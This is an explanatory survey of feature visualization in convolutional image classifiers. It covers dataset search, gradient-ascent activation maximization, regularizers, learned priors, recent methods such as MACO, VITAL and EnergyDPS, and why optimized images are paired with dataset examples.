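# Feature visualization in convolutional neural networks: what it can explain, what it cannot, and why it is combined with other methods

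## Units, optimized images and dataset examples

Feature visualization, which much of the literature calls activation maximization, is a method for studying neural networks that process images. A researcher picks one part of a trained network and uses optimization to create an image that activates this part strongly. The image is evidence about what the part responds to. The main alternative, which needs no optimization, is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and pick out the ones that activate the same part most.

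Both methods exist because the inside of a network is hard to read. Training sets the weights automatically, and AlexNet, a widely used image classifier from 2012, has 60 million of them, according to *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015). Neuroscientists faced a similar problem much earlier. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces the basic idea to the 1950s, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from cells in its visual cortex. One cell fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles, and the bar became that cell's "preferred stimulus". Unlike Hubel and Wiesel, an experimenter studying an artificial network has access to every weight, so a computer can work out how to change the picture to increase the response.

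### What a convolutional network computes

A convolutional neural network takes an image as a grid of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, each of which computes new grids from the previous ones. The basic operation uses a filter, a small block of weights that covers, for example, 7 by 7 pixels. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight that falls on it, and adds up the products. It repeats this at regular intervals across the image and usually replaces negative results with zero. This produces a new grid, called a channel, with high numbers wherever the patch matched the filter. Each number in the channel is an activation. A layer applies many filters and so has many channels. From the second layer on, a filter covers a patch of all the channels in the layer below, so the network can respond to combinations, such as two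 edges that meet in a corner.

Most work on feature visualization has used one network, InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) gives its full layout. It has 22 layers with weights and takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer has 64 channels, each a grid of 112 by 112. Later layers have smaller grids and more channels, with 512 channels of 14 by 14 in the middle of the network and 1,024 channels of 7 by 7 at the end. Most of the network consists of nine blocks called Inception modules, which later papers name mixed3a to mixed5b. Each module runs filters of several sizes in parallel and stacks their outputs. After the last module, the network averages each of the 1,024 channels over its grid and uses these averages to compute 1,000 class scores, or logits, one for each kind of object it can classify. A final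 step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Researchers usually treat a channel as the unit of study in such a network. The module mixed4a alone produces 100,352 activations, far too many to study one by one, but they belong to only 512 channels. Every position in a channel applies the same filter to a different patch of the image, so researchers usually average the channel's activation over all positions, which gives one number per image. This still leaves 5,488 output channels across the nine modules of InceptionV1.

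One of the best-known units is in a close relative of AlexNet. Yosinski and colleagues built a program that displays every channel live while a person moves in front of a webcam, and they noticed that channel 151 of the fifth convolutional layer became active wherever a face appeared. It responded to the faces of humans, a cat and lions, across changes in pose and lighting. The training data has no "face" class, but Yosinski and colleagues suggest that the network learned to detect faces because they provide partial information that helps it recognize other things.

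That training data was ImageNet, as it was for InceptionV1. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe how they assembled the version that most researchers use. They queried Flickr and other search engines for photographs of each category, then paid online workers to confirm that the photographs matched the category. The 2012 edition has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, plus 50,000 validation images. Of those classes, 120 are dog breeds, which matters to anyone who studies units. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* reports that one automatic labelling method found 95 dog channels in VGG, another ImageNet network. InceptionV1 won the 2014 ImageNet competition with an error rate of 6.67%, counting an error when the right label was missing from the top five guesses. That result averaged the predictions of seven networks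 over 144 crops of each picture. A single network with a single crop, which is closer to what researchers study, had an error rate of 10.07%.

The features in InceptionV1 progress roughly from edges in the early layers to textures, patterns, parts of objects and then objects in the later ones, according to Google Research's short announcement *Feature Visualization* (2017). This account is based on optimized images, so using it to prove that optimized images are accurate would be circular. Network Dissection, the labelling method behind the count of dog channels, provides some independent support. It compares the regions where a channel is active with regions that people have marked by hand. According to *Learned Features*, it also finds colours and textures in the lower layers and parts and objects in the higher ones.

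### Two ways to find what a unit responds to

For someone without a webcam program, the direct way to learn what channel 151 responds to is to search a dataset. In the procedure given in the course slides of Georgia Tech's *CS 4803 / 7643*, a researcher picks a layer and a channel, runs many images through the network, and records the channel's values. Sorting the images by value puts the strongest activators at the top. These are the unit's dataset examples, and Nguyen and colleagues say that researchers commonly study the top nine. Images from the middle or bottom of the ranking can also be informative.

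The alternative is to create the image. Written as a formula, the task is to find

x∗ = argmaxₓ [ f(x) − R(x) ]

Here x is any image of the size the network accepts, including images that no one could photograph. f(x) is the activation of the chosen unit when the network processes x. For a channel of mixed4a, f(x) is the average of 14 × 14 = 196 activations. R(x) is a penalty that grows as x becomes less like a natural image. Without it, the result tends to be noise that activates the unit strongly but that people can't interpret. "Argmax" means the image that makes the expression in brackets largest, rather than the largest value itself, and x∗ denotes that image. Many papers multiply R by a factor λ to set the strength of the penalty.

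No one can try every possible image, so the search proceeds by gradient ascent. It begins with an image x₀ of random noise. The computer works out the gradient ∂f/∂x, which states for every pixel value how fast the activation would rise if that value increased slightly. It then shifts all the pixels a small step in that direction:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂f/∂x

where ε is the size of the step. (With a penalty, the gradient of f − R takes the place of the gradient of f.) The cycle repeats until the activation passes some threshold or a set number of steps has gone by. Training a network uses the same machinery the other way round, adjusting the weights while the images stay fixed. Gradient ascent climbs to a nearby peak, which need not be the highest one, so in practice an optimized image only approximates x∗.

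Dataset search and optimization both maximize f(x), but the search considers only images in the dataset and can drop R because those images are already natural. Yosinski and colleagues call the search "dataset-centric" because it needs a collection of images as well as the network, and the optimization "network-centric" because in its plain form it needs only the network. The usual argument for showing the results side by side is that each method partly makes up for the other's weaknesses.

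Instead of a channel, the function f can represent one activation at one position, a whole layer, or a class score. If f is the probability of "goose" after the softmax, the optimization can raise it by lowering the scores of all the other classes, without making the image any more like a goose. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximized the score before the softmax, and most later work does the same.

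The formula is still commonly used. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) applies it with f as the summed activation of several units that contributed to a prediction. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the same two methods, which it calls dataset search and activation maximization, and then proposes a new way to choose the penalty.

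### Attribution, facets, polysemantic units and directions

Readers easily confuse feature visualization with attribution, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert note in *Feature Visualization* (2017) that some of the literature has used the name "feature visualization" for attribution. Attribution starts from an existing image and marks the parts that contributed to an activation or a decision. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes an early version, which covers parts of a photograph and records how the classifier's output changes. Simonyan and colleagues used a quicker method, computing the gradient of the class score with respect to the photograph's pixels and displaying its magnitude at each pixel. Bright spots mark where a small change would alter the score most. Feature visualization uses the same kind of gradient to turn an image into a new one over many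 steps, rather than computing it once to map an existing image. A heat map over a photograph of a dog can show that a unit responds to the snout, but not whether it would respond as strongly to a wheel.

Some units respond to more than one kind of thing. A facet is one of several visually different kinds of input that activate the same unit. Olah and colleagues show a channel of mixed5a that responds to several kinds of ball, which look quite different but are clearly variations on one idea. A polysemantic unit responds strongly to several unrelated things. For example, unit 55 of mixed4e responds to the faces of cats and foxes and also to the bodies of cars. The border between the two cases depends on what a person counts as one idea. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists three separate bodies of work that report vision units with unrelated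 triggers.

A direction is a weighted combination of the units in a layer, treated as one feature. Its activation is the sum Σ wₖaₖ(x), where aₖ(x) is the activation of unit k and wₖ is its weight. Feature visualization can optimize an image for this sum in the same way as for a single unit. When Olah and colleagues added a unit for black-and-white images to a unit for mosaics, the optimized image was a black-and-white mosaic. They also found that random directions often seemed interpretable, though less often than single units. More recent work tends to use a second network to find directions. One example is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active directions out of many. *SALVE* (2025) creates optimized images for the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds.

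### Origins

The method dates from 2009, before convolutional networks dominated image recognition. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) noted that a unit could be characterized by the samples that activate it most, but that the search need not be limited to existing samples. They held the overall magnitude of the image fixed instead of using a penalty. Their networks were small and not convolutional, and their images were 28 by 28 pixel handwritten digits and 12 by 12 pixel patches of natural scenes. To their surprise, nine random starts mostly led to about the same picture, which suggested that each unit had a single preferred pattern. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, however, the optimization no longer converged on one answer.

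In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues became, by their own account, the first to apply the idea to convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. It became widely known in June 2015 through *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015). They started from photographs instead of noise and amplified whatever a chosen layer already responded to, so a cloud that slightly resembled a bird turned into a detailed bird. These pictures became known as DeepDream. In a 2017 article in the online journal Distill, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert brought the scattered techniques together and published optimized images for every channel of InceptionV1. The article is also an early source of the advice to combine methods, concluding that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding."

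### What people want from the images

Optimized images and dataset examples can serve different purposes, some of which require much more of them than others. The least demanding is suggesting a hypothesis about a unit. In an example from Olah and colleagues, a single optimized image for unit 143 in mixed4a showed two eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. They then generated more optimized images, forcing them to differ from one another. Some had no eyes, and the guess shifted to the texture of fur. For this purpose, the images only need to lead to an idea worth testing, and a wrong first guess does little harm.

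Someone may also want to predict which of two new photographs, neither used in the explanation, will activate the unit more. Olah and colleagues checked their guess about fur against dataset examples and found it broadly correct. The images that strongly activated the unit even included a spoon whose colour and texture were close to dog fur. However, this example covers only one unit and was judged by eye. A proper test would need many units, and people who rely only on the images.

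Knowing what causes a channel to activate requires more than predicting when it will. In an example from *Learned Features*, every photograph that activates a channel contains both a dog and a tennis ball. A person could predict the channel's activation on similar photographs quite well, but to know whether the dog or the ball is responsible, they would need to know what happens when one of them is absent. Olah and colleagues claim that optimization's particular strength is separating the things that cause a response from those that merely occur alongside them.

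The most demanding purpose is to verify a whole model, for example to show that a classifier has learned the right features and has no hidden faults. Mordvintsev and colleagues found such a fault when they optimized an image for the class "dumbbell" and got dumbbells with muscular arms attached, perhaps because the training photographs had never shown a dumbbell without someone holding it. Showing that a model has no faults is much harder. *Learned Features* warns that, with thousands of interacting channels, a person could look at every optimized image and still not understand the network.

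## How an optimized image is made

The formula x∗ = argmaxₓ [ f(x) − R(x) ] does not specify what f measures, what R penalizes, or how the computer stores and updates the image during the search. Different choices can produce very different images for the same unit, so drawing a conclusion about the unit requires knowing how these choices affected the image.

### Choosing what to maximize

The objective affects the layout of the image. Maximizing a single activation changes only the patch of the image that affects it, whereas maximizing a channel's average over all positions rewards the pattern wherever it appears, so the pattern tends to repeat across the image. The DeepDream objective in *Feature Visualization* sums the squares of all the activations in a layer. Squaring favours activations that are already large, because the gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a.

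Researchers usually maximize a class score rather than its probability, which can rise just because other scores fall. There may also be a purely numerical reason for this. If aᵢ is the score of class i and sᵢ is its probability, the gradient of the probability is

∂sᵢ/∂x = sᵢ · ( ∂aᵢ/∂x − Σⱼ sⱼ ∂aⱼ/∂x )

With 1,000 classes and an image of noise, the probability sᵢ may be around 0.001. Because sᵢ multiplies the rest of the gradient, the first steps of the search barely change the image. Nguyen and colleagues prefer to maximize the logarithm of the probability, whose gradient is the same but without the factor sᵢ, and report that this works well. Olah and colleagues tried a closely related fix and saw no improvement, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

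The raw score and the log-probability are both reasonable objectives, but the images they produce mean different things. An image that maximizes the raw score for "hartebeest", an African antelope, is likely to activate the "impala" unit strongly as well, because the two animals look alike. Maximizing the log-probability favours features that distinguish a hartebeest from an impala.

Once the objective is fixed, the rest of the procedure is much the same for every use. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) describes this similarity among DeepDream, feature visualization and style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another. All three define the desired image by a network's internal activations, then optimize the pixels to match.

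### Why the plain procedure produces noise

Nguyen and colleagues started from a random image and maximized the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, without a penalty. The network classified the result as a bell pepper, but to a person it looks like coloured static. According to Olah and colleagues, adjusting the step size does not help. If the optimization runs for long enough, some of the real pattern usually appears, but the noise still dominates.

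This noise is high-frequency. Any image can be written as a sum of waves. Low frequencies represent gradual changes, such as a sky that darkens towards the top, and high frequencies represent changes from one pixel to the next. The optimized image has far more energy in the high frequencies than a photograph does.

The same gradient ascent can start from a photograph instead of noise. A barely noticeable change is then often enough to alter the network's classification, for example from "school bus" to "ostrich". Such a picture is called an adversarial example, and the static that the network classifies as a bell pepper seems to be closely related. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) note in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that the noise is less common in networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which supports the connection.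 The static is a correct result of a search for what activates the unit most, because the unit does respond strongly to it, but it reveals little about what activates the unit in photographs.

Part of the noise arises because many layers shrink their grids by applying their filters only at every second position (a stride of 2). In an example from *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), a 2 by 2 filter with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves across a 16 by 16 image in steps of two, so each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight. The gradient of the summed output is then 1 for three of every four pixels and −1 for the fourth, which forms a regular grid regardless of the image's content. With a stride of 1, each pixel away from the border would be multiplied by all four weights, and its gradient would be their sum, 2.

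Larger filters can cause a similar problem when they overlap unevenly, as Odena, Dumoulin and Olah explain in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (2016). If the stride does not divide the filter's width, some pixels fall under more filter positions than others. With a width of 3 and a stride of 2, some pixels fall under twice as many positions as others along each axis, and so up to four times as many in two dimensions. InceptionV1's first layer has filters of width 7 and a stride of 2, so some pixels fall under 16 filter positions and others under 9.

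Max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small window, has a comparable effect. During backpropagation, the whole gradient goes to the position that held the maximum. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured the frequencies in the gradients of a ResNet50, a deeper network than InceptionV1. The share of high frequencies jumped at each max-pooling layer, both in the trained network and in an untrained copy. When they replaced max pooling with average pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly, the high frequencies clearly decreased. They also found that a gradient without its high frequencies predicted the effect of small changes to the image almost as well as the full gradient.

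These results make it likely that much of the high-frequency content in the gradient comes from the architecture more than from anything the network learned. They don't explain why the finished noise image still produces a high activation when the network processes it in the forward direction. Odena and colleagues suggest that uneven gradients might make networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, but they did not test this. Olah and colleagues say that they do not fully understand the noise.

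### Penalties and transformations

The most direct remedy is to penalize high frequencies. R(x) can be the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Alternatively, the computer can blur the image slightly at every step:

xₜ₊₁ = r(xₜ) + ε · ∂f/∂x

where r is the blur. Blurring has the same effect as a penalty on each wave in the image that grows with its frequency. Both methods remove real edges and fine textures along with the noise, so a unit that responds to fine hatching may appear to prefer a smooth surface. A bilateral filter, which blurs within regions but less across edges, reduces the damage. Many researchers also penalize the sum of the squared pixel values. This L2 penalty pulls every pixel back towards the average colour and prevents extreme intensities.

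Penalties of this kind control only local statistics. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image optimized for "bell pepper" often contains several scattered pieces of pepper instead of one whole vegetable. The network may have learned to recognize only shiny green skin. It may also have learned the whole shape, with the pieces appearing because adding more skin is the easiest way for a pixel-by-pixel search to raise the score. The image alone does not show which explanation is correct. Some researchers have obtained more coherent objects by concentrating the changes near the centre or by starting from an average of training photographs. However, when the search starts from such an average, the shape of a whole pepper may come from the photographs.

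Another remedy is to shift, rotate or resize the image slightly at random before each step. The optimization then maximizes the average of f(τ(x)) over random transformations τ, so a pattern that works only at one exact alignment raises the average very little. Random shifts, or jitter, also counteract the grid caused by strides, because the grid falls on different pixels each time. Odena and colleagues got severe artifacts when they ran DeepDream with the network in a fixed position, and much weaker ones when they moved the network at every step. The transformations are kept small because larger ones could hide a unit's sensitivity to angle, size or position, while small ones leave most of the content intact.

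Researchers still use these methods. *SALVE* combines total variation, an L2 penalty and random transformations. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026), which studies a network for pictures of nerve cells, adds a penalty on pixel values to produce dark backgrounds, which make the images resemble the laboratory pictures. The dark background is therefore not evidence about the unit.

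### Optimizing in a different basis

The main technical contribution of *Feature Visualization* is a change in how the computer stores the image. Instead of pixel values, it stores the strength of each wave, z, and computes the pixels with an inverse Fourier transform F⁻¹:

x = F⁻¹(w · z)

The weights w are large for low frequencies and small for high ones, following the distribution of energy in natural images. A step of a given size in z therefore changes broad shapes more than fine detail. The red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together, so Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training set and used them to define colour coordinates that vary independently.

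This is called preconditioning in optimization theory. It leaves the peaks of f in place but changes the path of gradient ascent, and so may change which peak is reached. Olah and colleagues were unsure whether it only speeds up the search or also acts as a regularizer. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving as they gave it exponentially more steps, as if it were moving slowly towards the same place, which suggests that preconditioning only speeds up the search. But with every other regularizer turned off, preconditioning still reduced high-frequency noise. In either case, high frequencies can still appear if the gradient consistently favours them, whereas a penalty would counteract them throughout.

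The images in the 2017 article combine this basis with random transformations. The full recipe takes 2,560 steps with Adam, a common optimizer that adapts the step size for each stored number, at a learning rate of 0.05. At every step, the program transforms the image as follows before it computes the gradient:

1. pad the image by 16 pixels to avoid artifacts at the edges
2. shift it by up to 16 pixels
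3. scale it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05, chosen at random
4. rotate it by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5
5. shift it again by up to 8 pixels
6. crop off the padding.

The recipe uses no generative model, and the only information it takes from reference photographs is the colour correlations. The evidence that it works is visual. Olah and colleagues showed results with and without the new basis and judged those with it "a lot better", but acknowledged that fair comparisons are difficult because each version needs its own settings.

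### Producing several facets

Starting the optimization from different random images often produces similar results, so it doesn't reveal the other kinds of images that activate a unit. Olah and colleagues therefore optimize a batch of images together and add a term to the objective that rewards differences between them.

The term starts from a Gram matrix, borrowed from style transfer. For each image, the program takes the channels of a layer and computes

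Gᵢⱼ = Σ layer[x, y, i] · layer[x, y, j]

with the sum over all positions x, y. The entry Gᵢⱼ is large if channels i and j are active at the same places. Because the sum runs over the whole grid, the matrix records which features occur together but not where. The diversity term then compares every pair of images a and b:

C = − Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} ( vec(Gₐ) · vec(G_b) ) / ( ‖vec(Gₐ)‖ · ‖vec(G_b)‖ )

Here vec flattens a matrix into one list of numbers. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which equals 1 when they are proportional. Maximizing C together with the activation produces images that all activate the unit but differ in texture and content. For unit 97 of mixed4a, this produced four distinct curved patterns, while simple optimization had produced one.

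Olah and colleagues report that a term rewarding differences between images can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, merely because they make one image different from the rest. The images may also differ in unnatural ways. For the unit that responds to balls, a person might want a football in one image and a golf ball in another, but the term doesn't distinguish between these categories. Nguyen and colleagues object that nothing determines how different the images should be or how to measure the difference. They describe several alternatives, including starting each run from the average of a different cluster of training photographs and activating a second unit at the same time. Maximizing "candle" together with "castle" gave a castle on fire, while "candle" with "piano" gave a candle on a piano. An extra image from any of these methods may show another facet of what the unit responds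 to, but someone still has to check.

### Learned priors

Hand-written rules capture only a few properties of photographs. A learned prior replaces them with a generative model trained on real images. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) introduced a widely used version called DGN-AM. Its generator G turns a code h of 4,096 numbers into an image, and the optimization changes the code instead of the pixels:

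h∗ = argmaxₕ [ f(G(h)) − R(h) ]

Each step changes many pixels together, and the search is limited to images that the generator can produce. The results were far more realistic than earlier ones, with natural colours and whole objects, but they were less varied and resembled the nine photographs that activated the unit most.

Later methods use stronger generators. *DEXTER* (2025) optimizes a text prompt for Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights stay fixed, until the generated picture activates the chosen units. In *Structured Visual Landscape*, Zhao and Wang (2026) combine a diffusion model with an autoencoder, which compresses images into codes. They train the codes to reflect the activations of the chosen units or brain regions, then edit a code directly instead of optimizing each image separately. They report stronger control over activations and more realistic images than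 a recent competing method.

The drawback is that a detail in the picture may come from the generator. If a bird appears on a branch, the unit may respond to the bird, or it may respond to the branch while the generator adds a bird because its training photographs often had one. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a powerful prior is more likely to mislead for this reason. But they also found that DGN-AM could produce blurry, cut-up and wrongly coloured images when the network under study had been trained on such images. The generator could therefore show some things it had not been trained to draw. Those changes were large and affected whole images, so the test does not show that small details are reliable. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* also acknowledges that its prior did not work equally well for other architectures. If two networks produce different images,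 the difference might therefore reflect how well each network suits the generator.

### From no regularizer to dataset search

Nguyen and colleagues express all these methods as versions of one update rule:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ · ∂log p(y|xₜ)/∂x + ε₂ · ∂log p(xₜ)/∂x + noise

The ε₁ term moves the image towards a higher activation of the chosen unit y. The ε₂ term moves it towards images that are more probable under the prior p(x), and the noise adds variety. Without a regularizer, p(x) is the same for every image, and the result looks like static. An L2 penalty corresponds to a bell-curve prior centred on the average image. A total variation penalty makes smooth images more likely, and a generator favours images it can produce.

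*Feature Visualization* arranges the methods from weak to strong regularization, with dataset search at the strong end. With little regularization, the image reflects almost only the network, but it may show a response that never occurs in practice. A strong prior makes the image look familiar, but it also brings back correlations from the training photographs. If dogs and tennis balls appear together in the data, a good enough generator will tend to draw them together. A strong prior therefore reduces optimization's advantage over dataset search.

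No setting avoids both risks. Creating images of the same unit with different priors provides a partial check. A detail that appears in all of the images is less likely to come from any one prior, although generators trained on similar photographs could share the same bias.

### Fixing the frequency spectrum: MACO

The 2017 recipe was developed on InceptionV1, and Fel and colleagues argue that it fails on larger, newer networks no matter how many transformations one adds. They optimized images for the 1,000 classes of a vision transformer, a newer type of classifier that is not convolutional, and found that these images had, on average, much more high-frequency energy than ImageNet images. Older networks such as VGG did not have this problem. Fel and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that the extra weight on low frequencies is no longer enough in very deep networks.

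Their method, MACO, turns the preference into a hard constraint. Each wave in an image has a magnitude r, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which is its position. MACO sets every magnitude to the average over a set of natural images and optimizes only the phases:

φ∗ = argmax_φ average of f( τ( F⁻¹( r · e^{iφ} ) ) ) over random transformations τ

MACO fixes the magnitude of each frequency and optimizes only the phase, which halves the number of values to optimize and prevents high-frequency noise from building up. The approach draws on experiments showing that people rely more on phase than magnitude to recognize objects. MACO needs only 256 steps and two transformations, added noise and a random crop that covers about a quarter of the image on average. The crop may be a drawback, because each small crop has to activate the unit by itself, which probably encourages the pattern to repeat.

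Fel and colleagues used three automatic scores to evaluate 500 class images for each of three networks. The plausibility score measures how far an image is from photographs of its class in the network's intermediate activations. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the activations of a whole set of generated images with those of real ones. Lower is better for both. For ResNet50V2, MACO had a plausibility score of 1,248, against 1,837 for the 2017 recipe, but their FIDs were close, at 312.66 and 318.15. The transferability score measures whether other classifiers recognize the images. VGG16 correctly classified 90% of MACO's images for ResNet50V2, against 20% for the older recipe.

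The first two scores are better for images that resemble photographs, and MACO's design partly guarantees that resemblance. Fel and colleagues left learned priors out of the comparison because these would inevitably get better scores, and the same reasoning limits what can be concluded from MACO's scores. When they tested individual components on one transformer, the images that looked most natural were not the ones that activated the unit most. The full method reached a class score of 5.12 with an FID of 211. Without the transparency mask, the crop and the noise, the class score rose to 11.7, but the FID worsened to 324.5.

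A fixed spectrum can also hide features that a unit responds to. If a unit responds to fine, regular stripes, MACO can't give that frequency more energy than it has in an average photograph. Fel and colleagues accept that revealing a spurious feature may require an unnatural spectrum and that realistic images are not necessarily good explanations, so they also ran an experiment with people. Other researchers have adopted MACO, including in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*.

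### Matching real activations: VITAL

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, found that MACO's images were still repetitive and contained irrelevant features. Their method optimizes a new image until its activations in several earlier layers have the same distribution as those of a set of reference images, instead of maximizing the target's activation. For a class, the references are random photographs of that class. For a channel inside the network, they are the patches of training images that activate it most.

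VITAL compares distributions by sorting the activations. Suppose a channel has the values 3, 0 and 5 at three positions of the new image and the values 1, 4 and 2 in a reference. VITAL sorts the reference values into 1, 2 and 4 and assigns them to the new image's positions by rank, so the targets are 2, 1 and 4. The loss is the average squared difference between the values and their targets, which is 1 here. It doesn't depend on where in the image the values occur. If the image contained twenty dog faces, too many positions would have high values, and the loss would rise.

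Matching everything in the references would also copy their backgrounds. For example, the reference patches for a unit that responds to a bird's beak often contain grass, so channels for grass are active in them too. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much it contributed to the chosen unit's activation. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes a unit's activation backwards through the network and divides it among the earlier activations. In an example with a unit for ears, one earlier channel was strongly active in the background but had little relevance, and the weighting kept the background out of the optimized image.

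Görgün and colleagues report three automatic scores. Accuracy is the share of class images that the network under study assigns to the right class. FID has the same meaning as before, and the CLIP score is the share of images correctly labelled by a separate model trained on pictures and captions. The results for ResNet50 were:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | FID (lower is better) | CLIP, first guess (%) |
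|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 Fourier recipe | 21.30 | 422.44 | 6.73 |
| MACO | 29.43 | 360.74 | 12.87 |
| DeepInversion | 100.00 | 35.76 | 29.90 |
| VITAL | 99.90 | 58.79 | 66.62 |
| Real ImageNet images | – | – | 69.11 |

DeepInversion, an earlier method, also uses feature statistics but works only for classes. Görgün and colleagues admit that the FID is aligned with what VITAL optimizes. The FID ranking of methods also varies between networks, and the 2017 recipe had a better FID than MACO on three of their five. The low accuracy of MACO's images is hard to reconcile with the high transferability Fel and colleagues found. The two teams used different versions of ResNet50 and different image sizes, so results for a competing method seem to depend heavily on its settings.

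The CLIP score is the most independent of the three, and VITAL's advantage on it is large. However, an ordinary photograph of the class would also score well on all three. Because VITAL builds its images to match such photographs, the scores show that the images are recognizable, not that the network relies on the features they display. VITAL is also closer to dataset search than MACO is, because it uses top-activating patches. Görgün and colleagues also tested whether people understand the images, but that doesn't establish whether the network processes them as it does photographs.

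### Sampling instead of maximizing: EnergyDPS

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* objects to searching for a single best image, because the most probable point in a high-dimensional space is usually unlike a typical sample. For example, a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions peaks at its centre, but nearly every random sample lies about 10 units away. An image that maximizes f(x) − R(x) may likewise be a super-stimulus, unlike the unit's normal inputs. The penalty also acts as a hidden prior that nobody chose for its accuracy. The paper criticizes dataset search too, because photographs selected by a cut-off tend to lie just above it, and a small change in the cut-off can replace many of them.

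Its alternative is to describe a whole distribution of images. Let p be the distribution of natural images. Among all distributions whose average activation reaches a chosen level, the paper looks for the one that differs least from p. The solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp( β · f(x) )

When β = 0, samples from q are ordinary photographs. As β grows, images that activate the unit become more common, without a sharp cut-off. Finding the single most probable image under q would be equivalent to using the old formula with R(x) = −log p(x) / β, but the new method draws samples from q instead.

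A diffusion model replaces p. It starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps. At every step, the EnergyDPS algorithm predicts the finished image, computes the gradient of the unit's activation for that prediction, and uses the gradient to adjust the sample. Unlike *DEXTER*, it does not go through a text prompt, so its results are not limited to what a prompt can describe.

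In one of the paper's demonstrations, a second influence pulled the samples towards a fixed text prompt. As this influence grew stronger, the pictures changed substantially, but the chosen feature's activation stayed between about 16 and 18. A high activation therefore doesn't show that the feature is responsible for what appears in the picture. The paper presents this as a warning about text prompts, but the diffusion model's own biases could have the same effect.

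The main test used 100 features from a variant of the sparse autoencoder, trained on a recent convolutional version of the vision model DINOv3. The paper tuned each method to similar activation levels, then scored the images on two automatic measures of picture quality, where higher is better. On QualiCLIP, EnergyDPS scored 0.58, MACO 0.42 and DiffExplainer, a prompt-based method, 0.33. On NRQM, the scores were 6.78, 4.49 and 6.75. The paper's text describes EnergyDPS as comparable to MACO on NRQM and better than the prompt-based method, but by these numbers DiffExplainer is comparable and MACO is well below. Neither measure uses the network under study, and a diffusion model is trained to make good pictures, so high scores are expected. In a small blinded study, four people also rated how clearly each set of four images conveyed a common idea, on a scale from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92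 and MACO 1.92, but the features had no known meaning to check the ideas against.

EnergyDPS is slower than direct optimization and needs more memory. According to the paper, a prior based on natural images may also favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural inputs that matter for the model's behaviour. Adversarial static is an extreme example, and a method built to stay close to photographs is unlikely to reveal it.

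## Why optimized images and dataset examples are used together

Dataset search is simpler than optimization, needs no penalty or generator, and returns real images, so the more an optimized image resembles a photograph, the less reason there is to create it. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert justify using both methods by arguing that optimization can separate what causes an activation from what merely accompanies the cause in photographs, while dataset examples show a variety that a single optimized image lacks.

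### Separating causes from correlations

The main illustration in *Feature Visualization* shows four units in mixed4a, each with its top photographs next to an optimized image. For unit 6, the photographs suggest baseballs and the optimized image suggests stripes. The other pairs are animal faces and snouts (unit 240), clouds and fluffiness (unit 453), and buildings and sky (unit 492). Each caption is a question, such as "Baseball—or stripes?", but the article reports no test that would answer it, such as measuring unit 6's response to photographs of striped shirts. The text beside the images makes a stronger claim: "Optimization isolates the causes of behavior from mere correlations."

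An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 whenever an image contains a clearly visible eye, and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that every eye in the dataset belongs to a dog whose whole face is visible. The nine photographs at the top of the ranking all show dogs' faces, so a person will probably conclude that the unit responds to dogs' faces. The two hypotheses predict these activations:

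| Image | In the dataset? | If the unit responds to eyes | If the unit responds to dogs' faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's face with visible eyes | yes | 10 | 10 |
| Scene without a dog | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Eyes alone | no | 10 | 0 |
| Dog's face with the eyes covered | no | 0 | 10 |

The hypotheses make the same prediction for every photograph in the dataset, so looking at more of these photographs can't show which hypothesis is correct. Gradient ascent can produce images outside the dataset. Changing the pixels of a snout has no effect on this unit's activation, so their gradient is zero and the optimization does not produce a snout.

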